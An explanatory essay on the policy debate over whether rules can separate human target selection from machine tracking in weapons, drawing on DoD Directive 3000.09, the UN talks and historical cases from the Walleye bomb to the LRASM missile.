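# Human Target Selection and Machine Tracking: Can Software Show Where One Ends and the Other Begins?

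## The rule that a person selects and the machine tracks

An autonomous weapon, once someone switches it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the usual example of Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that entered US Navy service in 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. It searches, tracks and fires with no operator input during the engagement. With many other weapons, a person picks the target, and a missile or drone then follows and hits it.

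Many of the rules that governments have written or proposed allow a machine to follow a target that a person chose, but restrict a machine that chooses its own. Governments are now rewriting some of those rules. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed in November 2026 to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, though not the binding ban that many of them wanted. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its own directive on the subject.

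### The steps of an attack

In an invented case, a crew launches a loitering munition (a small drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving on a target) toward a farm where a scout has reported an enemy howitzer. Several steps follow before the explosion, and either the crew or the machine could do most of them. Soldiers call the whole process a kill chain, or a detect-to-engage sequence. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, recounts how the US military automated it piece by piece as technology improved.

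Searching means sweeping a sensor across an area, here a camera over the farm and its fields. Detecting means picking out something distinct from the background without yet establishing what it is, such as three warm shapes beside a barn. Classifying means putting each shape into a category, so that the three become a tractor, a lorry and a howitzer. When a machine detects and classifies possible targets, engineers call this automatic target recognition, or ATR. It commonly uses a detector, which is software that searches an image for objects of classes it has learned and gives each one a score. Whatever the method, the system holds some pattern of sensor data that it treats as a target, such as a shape or a radar signal. This pattern is usually called a target profile.

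Selecting means choosing which object the weapon will attack. Sari starts from the word's ordinary meaning, which requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart and a decision to prefer one. A landmine typically does not select in this sense, because it only reacts to whatever sets it off. Designation is selection by a person who marks an object, or a group of objects, as the target.

Tracking means following the object from one image to the next while both it and the camera move. A tracker starts from a position or a box around the object, called the seed, and estimates where the object is in each later image. The box may slide onto something else, which is called drift, or the tracker may lose the object altogether, for example when the howitzer passes behind the barn. Finding it again is called re-acquisition. This repeats a little of the earlier work, because the software must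 decide whether the howitzer that reappears is the same one. The last step, engaging, means using force against the selected target.

The order is looser than this makes it sound. A machine can track a dozen candidates before anyone selects one of them. The vocabulary is looser still, and "identify" is the worst offender. Sari finds at least five senses of it in the UN talks:

- detecting that an object is there at all
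- confirming that an object is the one the attacker had in mind
- matching an object to a stored profile
- building that profile before the mission
- judging that the object is a lawful military target

Two delegations can agree that a machine must not "identify" targets and mean quite different things.

Selection starts long before the launch. In a planned NATO operation, political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff then move candidates through a series of lists, and lawyers and intelligence officers remove some of them. The attacking unit must confirm that it has found the right object before it attacks. Sari concludes that selection is a chain of choices and that no weapon now in use makes all of them. Even a drone that searches for targets on its own looks for something that people told it to find. The argument about autonomous weapons is therefore mostly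 about the last choice, such as which particular howitzer to attack.

### From manual guidance to selection by class

Weapons differ in how much of that last choice is still undecided when the person's part ends. The seven arrangements below cover most cases, starting with the one that leaves the least to the machine.

1. Manual guidance: a person steers the weapon all the way to impact, as a gunner does who sends commands to a missile down a wire.
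2. Lock-on before launch: the seeker, meaning the sensor and processor in the weapon that find or follow a target, is already following the designated object at release. A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile locks it onto a tank, fires and can then take cover.
3. Lock-on after launch, with a person watching the video: the weapon flies first, and someone marks the target on the picture that its camera sends back. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, came close to this, since operators largely piloted it and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.
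4. Lock-on after launch, with nobody watching: the crew choose a target and release the weapon so that the target should lie inside the acquisition basket, the area in which the seeker can acquire something once it switches on. An aircraft might fire a missile that homes on radar signals at one known air-defence radar.
5. A person choosing among machine proposals: the software finds and classifies candidates and a human approves or rejects them, which is how the chief executive of Anduril, an American arms company, described its Altius drone in 2023.
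6. A person designating a group: a commander orders a strike on one particular formation of tanks, and the weapons settle which of them hits which tank.
7. A machine selecting by class: the Israeli Harpy flies to a set area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without asking anyone.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes manual guidance. It classifies everything from lock-on before launch to group designation as "semi-autonomous", and selection by class as autonomous.

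The sequence progresses less steadily than a numbered list suggests. One could argue for swapping two of its steps, because a person who approves a machine's proposal sees at least something of the object before the strike, whereas a crew that fires at a known radar and turns for home does not. A missile can also skip steps. Sari points out that a lock-on-after-launch missile shades into a weapon that searches by class if the crew widens the conditions of release so that the seeker may acquire any member of a class within a search area. The missile may be the same in both cases, but the cases differ in how large an area it is allowed to search and how sure the crew were of what was in it.

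### Why the rule appeals

The rule says that a machine may track and strike a target if a person selected it. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that selects its own targets needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding, with exceptions mainly for defences against incoming attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person selects, do not need that review.

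The rule lets governments keep their existing weapons, including homing missiles, which have been in service for decades. At the UN talks in March 2026, some delegations objected to draft wording that they thought might cover fire-and-forget missiles. Campaigners can accept this much too. The Future of Life Institute, which wants strict limits on autonomous weapons, grants that a weapon has no more autonomy than such a missile if a person fully sets its target, timing and method of attack.

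The rule also suits the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty applies to the specific object, not to its class. An attacker may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in the picture is a rocket launcher or a lorry. If a person selects the object before launch, that person can also verify it before launch and is clearly responsible for doing so.

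Engineers like the rule for a different reason, which is that it makes the drone less dependent on its radio link. CSIS calls this link the tether and treats it as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it, and most drones then drift off or fall. An onboard tracker removes the problem for the last stretch of the flight. Once the operator has marked the howitzer, the drone can hit it even if the link is jammed. The army gets a more reliable weapon, and a person still selects the target.

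The rule is attractive, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the jamming that leads an army to adopt machine tracking also gives it a reason to go on to machine selection. A tracker can follow a target only after it has been marked, so if the link fails before a person marks one, the drone must give up or find a target by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives operation with poor or no communications as the expected benefit of weapons that select their own targets, and CSIS wants drones that can find and identify targets without the link.

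A person can also select targets while deciding little about each one. A commander who designates a formation makes one decision that covers every tank in it. When software proposes the targets, the person may approve whatever appears on the screen. Sari reports that some states at the UN talks feared such rubber-stamping would be enough to keep a weapon outside the definition.

### Weapon, software or use

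Who selected the target could be a property of the weapon, of its software, or of how someone used it on a particular mission. Anyone checking the rule would have to examine the hardware in the first case, code that changes with each update in the second, and the mission record in the third.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the report that a UN expert group adopted in September 2026. The paragraph covers any system "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without its operator's intervention. Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic UN transcript, the chair told delegates that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function counts: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." But the paragraph treats the case differently when the attackers have themselves determined the specific group of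 targets. Whether they have done so is a fact about people and their plans, which nobody could learn by inspecting the weapon.

The case for software starts from the possibility that the target is chosen outside the weapon. CSIS argues that command software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones will soon be selecting targets as the Pentagon defines it. An inspector who opened one of those drones would find only a tracker. EJIL: Talk! adds that in a large network, a different component may select the target from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to tell beforehand which combination of parts makes up the autonomous weapon.

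The Congressional Research Service notes that US definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone could carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's design and operating procedures limit it so that a person makes the final decision. On that account, the Altius is semi-autonomous because of those choices and would become an autonomous weapon if they changed.

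A dispute over Libya shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards how a weapon was used. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, had attacked retreating fighters the year before without needing a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. STM rejects this and says a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes. The disagreement is about which mode the drones flew in, so a description of what a Kargu-2 can do will not resolve it.

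### Four tests for a boundary

To enforce the distinction between selecting and tracking, a regulator needs a feature that identifies weapons that select their own targets. Every such weapon must have the feature, or some will not be covered by the rule. Weapons that only track, such as the Javelin, must not have it, or the rule will cover them too. Software updates must not change whether a weapon has it, so that earlier findings still hold, and an outsider must be able to observe the feature.

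Few features pass all of these tests. A guidance wire, taken as a sign that a person selects the target, is visible to anyone, and no software update can remove it. But most weapons that follow a human-chosen target have no wire, and a manufacturer could load target-recognition software into a drone that has one. An onboard detector is no better as a sign that the machine selects the target. According to Anduril's chief executive, the Altius recognises targets but still waits for a person, while a drone that takes its orders from command software may need no detector at all.

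The Pentagon's directive already addresses the problem of updates. It requires senior review for an autonomous weapon that began as a modification of a non-autonomous one, and a new review when new algorithms or target sets take an approved weapon well beyond what was reviewed. The officials who carry out these internal checks can ask to see the code, but outsiders may not be able to. When the UN group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the text should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. If that view prevails in the instrument that states now plan to draft, a foreign inspector could examine only the hardware, the weapon's behaviour in trials and whatever records the owner agreed to show.

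## Seekers locked on before launch: Walleye, Maverick and Javelin

Lock-on before launch is the easiest case for the rule that a person selects and a machine tracks, because the operator can check that the seeker is following the target before releasing the weapon. Three American weapons cover much of the history: the Walleye glide bomb, which the Navy took into combat in 1967, the Maverick missile, in use since 1973, and the Javelin, which reached its first Army unit in 1996. With all three, a person looks at a picture and puts a mark on it. The information the seeker keeps from that picture changed a good deal over those thirty years.

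### Walleye: an edge in a television picture

*Holding the Course* (Lawson, 2022), part of the official history of the Navy's China Lake weapons laboratory, traces the idea to 1951. That year, a Navy team under Fred Alpers built a device that could find and follow edges on a video display. An edge is where brightness changes sharply, such as the line where a dark girder meets bright water. Six years later, two China Lake engineers, William Woodworth and Jack Crawford, expanded this into a tracking system that could steer a weapon.

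The Walleye was an unpowered, winged bomb with a television camera in its nose. The pilot saw the camera's picture on a cockpit monitor, with two vertical and two horizontal lines across it. The small square where the lines crossed defined the tracking area, according to the Navy training text *Walleye I*. The pilot lined up the target, started the lock, checked on the screen that the weapon was tracking, released it and left. The only record of the pilot's choice in the bomb was a pattern of light and dark. The guidance system compared the picture at lock-on with the current one and corrected the bomb's course, as described in the National Museum of the USAF's *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye I*.

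Such a pattern depends on the sun, so the Navy planned for the light when it attacked the Thanh Hoa Bridge in North Vietnam on 12 March 1967. Before the attack, the squadron received a scale model of the bridge and a movable lamp to stand in for the sun. *The Tale of Two Bridges* (2013), a US Air Force monograph, recounts how pilots and Army demolition experts used them to find a weak spot on the structure and the time of day when it would stand out best, which was 2:12 in the afternoon. Three Skyhawks dropped one Walleye each, and all three bombs struck the chosen spot within five feet of each other. The seekers had worked, but the warhead was too small to bring the bridge down.

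Early strikes elsewhere were just as accurate. *The Tale of Two Bridges* counts 65 hits from 68 further bombs that the Navy dropped on barracks, power plants and bridges. Lawson's *The Station Comes of Age*, an earlier volume of the China Lake history, reports 39 hits from more than 43 launches by the squadron during its 1967 tour, and eight direct hits from nine launches in an Air Force combat evaluation.

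The longer record covers the 629 first-model Walleyes dropped between 1966 and 1973. Its success rate is lower, at 71 percent, but the test for success was stricter. A bomb had to guide to within 15 feet of the target, explode and do damage. A dud that landed exactly on the aim point counted as a failure, so the figure reflects faults in the fuze and warhead as well as the tracker.

When the tracker itself failed, it was usually because the target did not stand out enough from its surroundings. Fog, dust and smoke also shortened the range at which a pilot could use the weapon. China Lake later fitted camera tubes that worked in deep red light, which haze scatters less.

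### Maverick: a patch inside a gate

A Maverick pilot did much the same as a Walleye pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-65 Maverick* describes the pilot choosing a target, putting the cross hairs over it, locking the seeker and firing. The Maverick's seeker followed a patch of the image, whereas the Walleye's followed an edge. Engineers call the frame around such a patch a gate, which the US patent *Apparatus and method for tracking a target* defines as a closely fitting enclosure that isolates one target from the rest of the image. Inside the gate, the first Mavericks tracked something brighter or darker than its surroundings. A later model used an infrared picture and tracked something hotter or colder.

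Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Many Battles of Maverick* (1983) reports that the television version scored 87 direct hits in 100 combat launches, most of them by Israel. Another five were deliberate near misses that disabled their target tanks. These are daylight results, because the television seeker did not work in the dark. It also could not find a camouflaged tank that blended into green vegetation, and according to the enthusiast site *F-16 Reference*, poor visibility or glint off water could make it lose its lock.

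The infrared version worked in the dark, but a general who oversaw Air Force development admitted that its tracker in the late 1970s "could be spoofed by cannon fire and hot rocks". After a redesign, the missile scored 20 direct hits in 26 test launches between December 1980 and August 1982. Only two of the six misses involved guidance; the others came from bad solder joints, an electrical fault and a coding error.

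GAO and the Air Force disagreed about how closely those tests resembled war. GAO (1983), the auditing office of the US Congress, pointed out that pilots had trained in the same areas where they flew the test missions and had made as many as fifteen passes in one mission, almost always in good visibility. The Air Force replied that wartime pilots would also fly repeatedly over ground they knew, with briefings on what to look for. That is a reasonable answer to the point about pilots, but it does little to address the point about visibility, because the seeker was meant for Central Europe and had flown only three missions in light drizzle.

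GAO also looked at breaklock, the testers' term for the seeker losing its target. In a European test in 1978, breaklock meant that the tracking gate drifted off the target without any action by the pilot. Testers in 1981 and 1982 excluded breaks caused by the pilot or the test set-up, so nobody can tell from the two sets of figures whether the missile improved. The later testers rated its ability to hold a lock as satisfactory, although deliberate countermeasures could still break the lock. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that even in the earlier trials, the Air Force worried more about breaking lock than about locking onto the wrong kind of object.

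Heat is a poor guide to what an object is. GAO cites research on tanks which found that weather, running time and other conditions changed the heat signature more than the type of vehicle did. A tank's heat signature could therefore differ more from one day to the next than it differed from another vehicle's on the same day. Snow on the ground could make a target easier or harder to see, depending on the snow's depth and the recent weather. Aircrews found the old television version better in the desert during the day, when everything is hot.

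No device of the time could tell an enemy tank from a friendly one at a useful distance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which wrote that "Target selection is the pilot's responsibility." One test pilot said he looked at where the tanks were pointing and how they were positioned relative to each other. The program's director expected pilots to rely heavily on their briefing. If they had been briefed that there was armour in an area and the screen showed vehicles in the expected formation, they could assume that these were the target. The missile received only a gate and a hot patch, and none of the pilot's reasoning.

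The pilots made mistakes too. In one test scenario, the valid targets were a large fuel bladder and 192 fuel drums, and the site also had two empty earth enclosures built to hold such bladders. This scenario was among the four mission types with the lowest rates of simulated launches at valid targets. If a pilot had locked a real missile onto an empty enclosure, a perfect tracker would have guided it there. A tracker's hit rate measures how well it follows the mark, so it can't show whether the pilot marked a valid target.

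### Javelin: a stored picture that changes in flight

The Javelin grew out of Tank Breaker, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *Tank Breaker/Javelin* dates the program to the 1970s. The Army wanted to replace the Dragon, a wire-guided missile whose gunner had to stay exposed and keep the sight on the tank for up to 11 seconds of flight.

A Javelin gunner uses two infrared pictures. The first comes from a sight on the launcher and is sharper, because the gunner has to recognise the target in it and decide whether it is friend or foe. The gunner then switches to the missile's own sensor, which produces a coarse picture of 64 by 64 points. The gunner closes a frame around the target until the target nearly fills it, then locks on and fires. The designers could accept a coarse sensor in the missile because the gunner has already recognised the target through the sharper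 sight.

The missile stores the part of the picture inside the frame. In each new picture, its tracker looks for the region that best fits the stored patch, using the image itself, its geometry and its movement, and then replaces the patch with the new view. The tracker must keep updating the patch because the target's appearance changes so much during the flight. In its usual mode the Javelin climbs steeply and dives on the tank from above, so a small shape that the gunner saw from the side becomes a large one seen from the top, and a picture fixed at launch would soon stop matching. However, an error in one update can carry over into the next, a weakness that modern trackers share.

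US troops fired more than 1,000 Javelins in the 2003 Iraq war. That figure includes every shot, whether or not it hit, so it is better evidence of soldiers' trust in the weapon than of how well the tracker stayed locked on its target.

The Javelin's tracker is much more capable than Walleye's, but neither needs a concept of what it is tracking, such as a tank or a bridge. Soldiers can also use the Javelin against buildings and bunkers. Each tracker's description of the target comes from the gunner's frame and the scene at that moment. This is the clearest difference from a weapon such as the Harpy, whose library of hostile radar signals exists before anyone has seen a particular radar.

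### What the machine settles after launch

Nobody steers a Javelin after it leaves the tube, and its electronics make any remaining decisions. They locate the target in each new image and determine when each phase of the flight begins. Near the end, they set the exact point of impact, which engineers call the "sweet spot". Before the warhead can detonate, a safety device checks, among other things, that the seeker is still locked on.

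The judgement of where on a target to aim has passed from people to the machine. At Thanh Hoa, demolition experts and pilots chose the spot on the bridge. A Javelin gunner marks a whole vehicle, and the tracker determines where on it to strike, which requires some general rule about where to hit a shape. Still, the rule applies to parts of an object the gunner has already selected.

Finding the target in each picture comes closer to selection. Sari takes selection to require alternatives, criteria and a preference. A tracker meets all three in a weak sense, because each new picture contains many places where the target might be and the tracker takes the best match. If smoke drifts across two similar tanks standing side by side, and the best match when it clears is the tank the gunner did not mark, the missile destroys a tank that no person selected.

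When a missile's tracker jumps from the tank the gunner marked to a neighbouring one, it seems more accurate to call this a tracking error than a selection by the machine. The gunner had framed a particular tank, and someone with a recording of the seeker's images could establish that the missile missed it. A Harpy that attacks one of two matching radars cannot make this kind of error, because nobody marked either radar. The distinction holds only while such jumps are rare. If a manufacturer knew that its tracker often jumped to a neighbouring vehicle, marking one tank would amount to little more than pointing the missile at a group.

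Short flights help to keep slips rare. The Javelin carries enough coolant to run its sensor for about 19 seconds, which covers the whole flight. At 500 miles an hour, the speed at which the Skyhawks dived on Thanh Hoa, Walleye would take almost two minutes to cover its full range of 16 miles, though the delay matters less against a bridge than against a lorry.

### When the lock comes before the choice

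In 1970 the Navy began work on a Walleye that could glide farther, but at that range the pilot could no longer see the target well enough to mark it. Lawson quotes Max Smith, who managed the program, as saying that at 30 nautical miles a pilot cannot pick out a door or a window, only something like a town or a bend in a river. The engineers added a radio link that carried the bomb's picture back to the cockpit. A pilot could lock the seeker onto a lake near the target, release the bomb, turn for home and move the mark to the target once it came into view.

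In one test Lawson describes, the pilot was supposed to lock onto a group of ten trailers and, after launch, shift the lock to a truck 8,000 yards down the road. Before release, the seeker locked onto the terrain to the left of the trailers. Ground control told the pilot to launch anyway, and the bomb flew toward that spot. After 38 seconds, the pilot took command and moved the lock to the trailers. Clouds then made the truck hard to find, so the controllers told the pilot to target the trailers again. The bomb hit one of them under manual control 132 seconds after launch, and the Navy counted the test as a success.

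That bomb was locked onto the wrong object before launch, and the pilot did not choose the trailer it hit until the bomb was in flight. A lock at release therefore does not prove that a person has already selected the target, even in a weapon that cannot recognise targets. By 1979 the Navy was converting all its Walleyes to the version with the radio link. The conversion let a pilot choose the target after release, but the bomb still could not choose one itself.

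## Weapons that lock on after launch

"Lock-on after launch" means that a weapon's seeker begins to follow a target only after launch, however the target was chosen. The term covers two quite different arrangements. In one, a person watches the seeker's video during the flight and marks the target on it. In the other, the weapon flies to an area, switches on its seeker and homes on whatever it finds there that matches its target criteria. The rule that a person selects and a machine tracks is easy to apply when a person marks the target during the flight, but much harder to apply when nobody is watching the seeker's video.

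### With and without someone watching

The later Walleyes had a radio link that let a pilot mark the target while the bomb was in flight. The modern Spike missiles, made by the Israeli company Rafael, also allow this. A gunner can fire one from behind a hill at a tank that is out of sight. The Spike LR, which infantry and vehicles carry, unreels an optical fibre as it flies, while the much longer-ranged Spike NLOS uses a radio link. Both links send the picture from the missile's nose back to the gunner, who looks for the tank, marks it and lets the tracker take over. The gunner can still move the mark to another vehicle, or steer the missile into an empty field if a bus pulls up. A gunner can also lock a Spike LR on before launch, as with a Javelin, so knowing which missile a crew fired is not enough to establish whether they locked it on before or after launch.

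This arrangement can give a person more control over the choice of target than a Javelin does, because the person decides later and with a closer view. However, the weapon depends on the fibre or radio link until the gunner has marked a target.

Anti-ship missiles such as the French Exocet and the American Harpoon traditionally have no link back to the crew that fires them. The crew have a position for the target, often only an echo on a radar screen. The missile navigates toward that position and turns on its own small radar for the last part of the flight, and nobody sees what that radar picks up. Lipton (2023), reporting for The New York Times, notes that crews generally cannot recall homing munitions after firing them. He quotes Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, comparing such a weapon to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". The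 comparison implies that the weapon can hit the wrong target, since a dog can run down the wrong man.

The idea dates back to the start of radar homing. CNAS traces it to the Bat, a glide bomb with its own radar that the US Navy used against ships in 1945.

### The acquisition basket

The acquisition basket is the area that a seeker covers when it switches on. Its size and position depend on where the weapon is at that moment, which way the sensor points, the sensor's range in the current weather, and any limits the crew have set on the search. The crew need the target to be inside the basket, or the weapon will miss it. They also need anything else that the seeker would accept as a target to be outside the basket.

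These two needs conflict. Suppose a crew know only that an enemy frigate is somewhere within a circle five miles across. A basket two miles wide will probably miss the frigate, and one ten miles wide will include both the frigate and any ferry crossing the area. Without changing the missile, the crew can get a more recent report of the frigate's position, which shrinks the circle, or wait until the ferry has gone. A designer could instead build a seeker that tells frigates from ferries, which would make a wide basket less of a problem. But such a seeker needs a stored description of what a frigate looks like, so the missile begins to resemble the Harpy, with its library of radar signals.

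How much of the target selection is left to the machine therefore depends on what is in the basket when the seeker switches on. Even a crude seeker will carry out the crew's choice if only one ship is there, but if there are four, the same seeker running the same code will determine which one the missile hits.

### The clause in Directive 3000.09

In the glossary of its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions as semi-autonomous on one condition. The crew's tactics, techniques and procedures must "maximize the probability" that, once the seeker switches on, its basket holds no targets except those an operator has already selected, either individually or as a specific group.

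The condition depends on the crew and the surroundings, not on the seeker's design. If a crew fired two identical missiles, one at a lone destroyer in an empty sea and the other into a busy shipping lane, only the first shot would clearly fit the clause. The second might also qualify on a generous reading, because "maximize" sets no minimum, and the best that careful tactics can achieve in a crowded strait may still be poor. The directive separately requires operators to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, which ought to stop the worst shots. But those duties govern whether a crew may fire, while the category determines whether senior officials must review the weapon before it enters service, years before anyone knows what will be in the basket.

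The clause is defensible. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, use "weapon system" to mean the munition together with the aircraft or ship that launches it, the sensors and the targeting process. On that view, the crew's procedures are part of what the Pentagon is classifying, so it is reasonable to classify by them. But anyone who has only the missile is then missing part of the system.

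The clause hardly changed between the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had "a human operator" where the 2023 text has "an operator", and the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. Scharre (2023), who annotated the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, judged that the substance of the whole definition had not changed.

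Two neighbouring entries did change, and both affect how the clause works. The 2012 glossary did not define a "specific target group", and Scharre says the omission caused considerable confusion. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla, and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. A crew therefore cannot meet the condition by selecting "enemy destroyers" and letting the missile find one. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the document.

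The other change is to the definition of "target selection". In 2012 it was the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 it became the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination sounds like a decision by someone in authority, whereas modern seekers routinely identify things. The drafters may not have intended a change in meaning, but the new wording makes it harder to argue that a missile that identifies its own target has not selected it.

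### Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Super Étendard jets, each carrying one Exocet missile, went looking for a British aircraft carrier. The pilots found a group of ships on radar, fired at a large echo from more than twenty miles away and turned for home without having seen any of the ships.

The missiles flew low over the water and switched on their radar seekers for the last few miles. British warships had fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that produce false radar echoes. By the usual British account, the chaff drew the missiles away from the warships, and the seekers then locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship with no chaff of its own. Twelve men died, and fire destroyed most of the helicopters on board, including three Chinooks that the land forces badly needed.

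The seekers had not malfunctioned. An Exocet of that period homed on a strong radar echo in roughly the right place, and a container ship produces such an echo. The pilots intended to hit a carrier, but the missile received only a position and some instructions about where to search. Unlike a Javelin that jumps from one tank to its neighbour, the Exocets had not locked onto a target before release, so there was no original lock to compare with the final one.

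Whether the machine overrode a human choice depends on how one describes the choice. If the pilots selected a carrier, the missiles hit the wrong ship. If they selected the British formation as a group, the attack went as planned, because the *Atlantic Conveyor* was part of it. The missiles would have behaved the same way in either case. The distinction also made little legal difference, because a ship carrying military helicopters to a war is a lawful target. That was luck, since the seekers would also have homed on a hospital ship of the same size.

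An American test in 1988 went worse in that respect. Gulf News' *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill*, a reprint of a 2014 New York Times article by John Markoff, reports that the US Navy fired a Harpoon without a warhead on a test range where an Indian freighter had strayed. The missile mistook the freighter for the target and hit its bridge, killing a member of the crew. The Pentagon's clause depends on precautions like keeping a test range clear of everything but the target. Here that precaution failed, and the seeker could not compensate.

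### Brimstone

Britain developed the Brimstone missile to destroy columns of Soviet tanks, but it did not enter service until 2005. The original version had a short-wavelength radar in its nose that worked through smoke and cloud. The aircrew did not have to see the tanks or keep anything pointed at them. The missile searched the ground ahead and compared the radar returns with stored descriptions of armoured vehicles. According to Gulf News, it could tell tanks from cars and buses without human help.

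The crew could set the point where the search began, so that the missile would ignore everything short of it, including friendly vehicles. They could also set boundaries beyond which the missile must not search, and if it found no suitable target within them, it would destroy itself. A Brimstone crew could therefore program part of the basket, whereas the Exocet pilots had relied mainly on aim and timing to control what was in it.

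These limits are a real safeguard, but they determine only where the missile may strike, so it could hit any vehicle inside the boundaries that matched the stored description. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a Brimstone with identical settings could be semi-autonomous or autonomous. It would be semi-autonomous if fired at a particular column that the crew knew was there, and autonomous if fired into the same box on the chance that some tanks might be in it, because "tanks" is a class of target, not a particular group of vehicles.

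British aircrews in Iraq and Afghanistan were fighting among civilians, and their rules of engagement required a person to identify each target, so a missile that searched for its own targets was of little use to them. By 2008 Britain had a second version, Dual Mode Brimstone, which added a laser sensor to the radar. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the chosen vehicle, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. The radar can help in the final stage, for example when the vehicle is moving fast. The change meant that a person designated the target again, and it is one of the few cases in which an air force made a weapon less independent because of the conditions it was fighting in.

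Dual Mode Brimstone kept its radar and could still search for targets if its software was changed to restore the old radar-only mode, an option that the manufacturer, MBDA, offered. An inspector who found a laser sensor in the nose might conclude that a person designates the target, and would be wrong whenever the radar-only software was loaded. The 2023 directive addresses this problem inside the Pentagon by requiring senior review of weapons that have both kinds of mode. Scharre points out that this wording is new.

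The Royal Air Force used the missile on a larger scale in Libya. On 16 September 2011, according to Gulf News, British aircraft fired two dozen Brimstones at a group of tanks that were shelling civilians, and a military spokesman said the missiles destroyed eight or more tanks at the same moment. The article presents this as an achievement of autonomous weapons, because people would have struggled to coordinate so many missiles. Under the directive, the attack would count as semi-autonomous if someone had selected that group of tanks beforehand. The aircraft fired at most three missiles for each tank destroyed, so some must have missed or struck a tank that another had already hit.

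### LRASM

The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) has provoked the sharpest argument over where lock-on after launch ends and machine selection begins. Lockheed Martin developed it to attack warships from long range when jamming has cut off satellite navigation and radio links. A B-1 bomber launched the first prototype off California on 27 August 2013. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) reports that the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, switched to autonomous guidance, then detected a moving, unmanned 260-foot ship by itself and hit it. Markoff's article adds that three ships were present and that the missile chose which one to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in a second test, the bomber sent the missile target updates in flight before the missile switched to its own guidance.

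In 2013 DARPA said the program aimed to develop an "autonomous" missile. By 2016, DARPA's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile* called the same weapon "semi-autonomous" and mentioned no technical change that would explain the new word.

In December 2013, Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns for limits on such weapons, asked officials at a DARPA event whether LRASM was an autonomous weapon, a classification that would have required senior review. They did not answer. Markoff later obtained confirmation that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud (2015) argues that, despite this label, the machine still makes a choice. The missile can search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship among several and plan its final approach, all without contact with a person. If a human is still considered to have selected the target, he argues, then selection can happen before the weapon starts looking,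 and the operator is sending it to hunt for a target.

Gubrud bases his argument on what happens as the missile approaches a ship it has not encountered before. Its sensors pick up radar and infrared signals that vary with viewing angle and weather, and that the enemy may be trying to falsify. The computer compares these signals with its database and produces a score. If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks. The threshold can be high, but if it required certainty, the missile would never attack. Gubrud calls this a decision, regardless of what a distant person intended. He would call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention. In his view, hitting the target the operator wanted shows only that the weapon has not malfunctioned yet.

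According to Gulf News, the Pentagon replied that the missile is only semi-autonomous and that humans are sufficiently involved in its decisions about targets and killing. The way the missile decides on a target is classified, so DARPA and Lockheed would not explain it, and outsiders cannot test the Pentagon's claim. Lockheed Martin's *LRASM Media Kit* describes the missile as designed to engage "pre-determined targets", which hints at why the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. Scharre was less dismissive than the Pentagon and told Markoff that it was "valid to ask if this crosses the line".

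Scharre and Horowitz defend the general approach more fully. They argue that people fear autonomous weapons as a future development, so a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong". Gubrud reports that they cited a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed on propeller noise, and argued that if it was autonomous, the whole debate would be pointless. They also proposed a clearer wording, reproduced in the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), which defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". Gubrud answered that even the Terminator would count as semi-autonomous under this definition if a human had named its victim.

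The torpedo is a good argument against Gubrud's definition but a weak one for the Pentagon's label. It shows that his definition covers many familiar weapons, which he accepts. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that common definitions of autonomous weapons already include anti-radiation missiles and many self-guided munitions. Gubrud would deal with this by listing the older types that a treaty should permit. But the torpedo's age is irrelevant to whether a new missile that sorts through a group of ships is doing the same thing as a torpedo that homes in on a noise.

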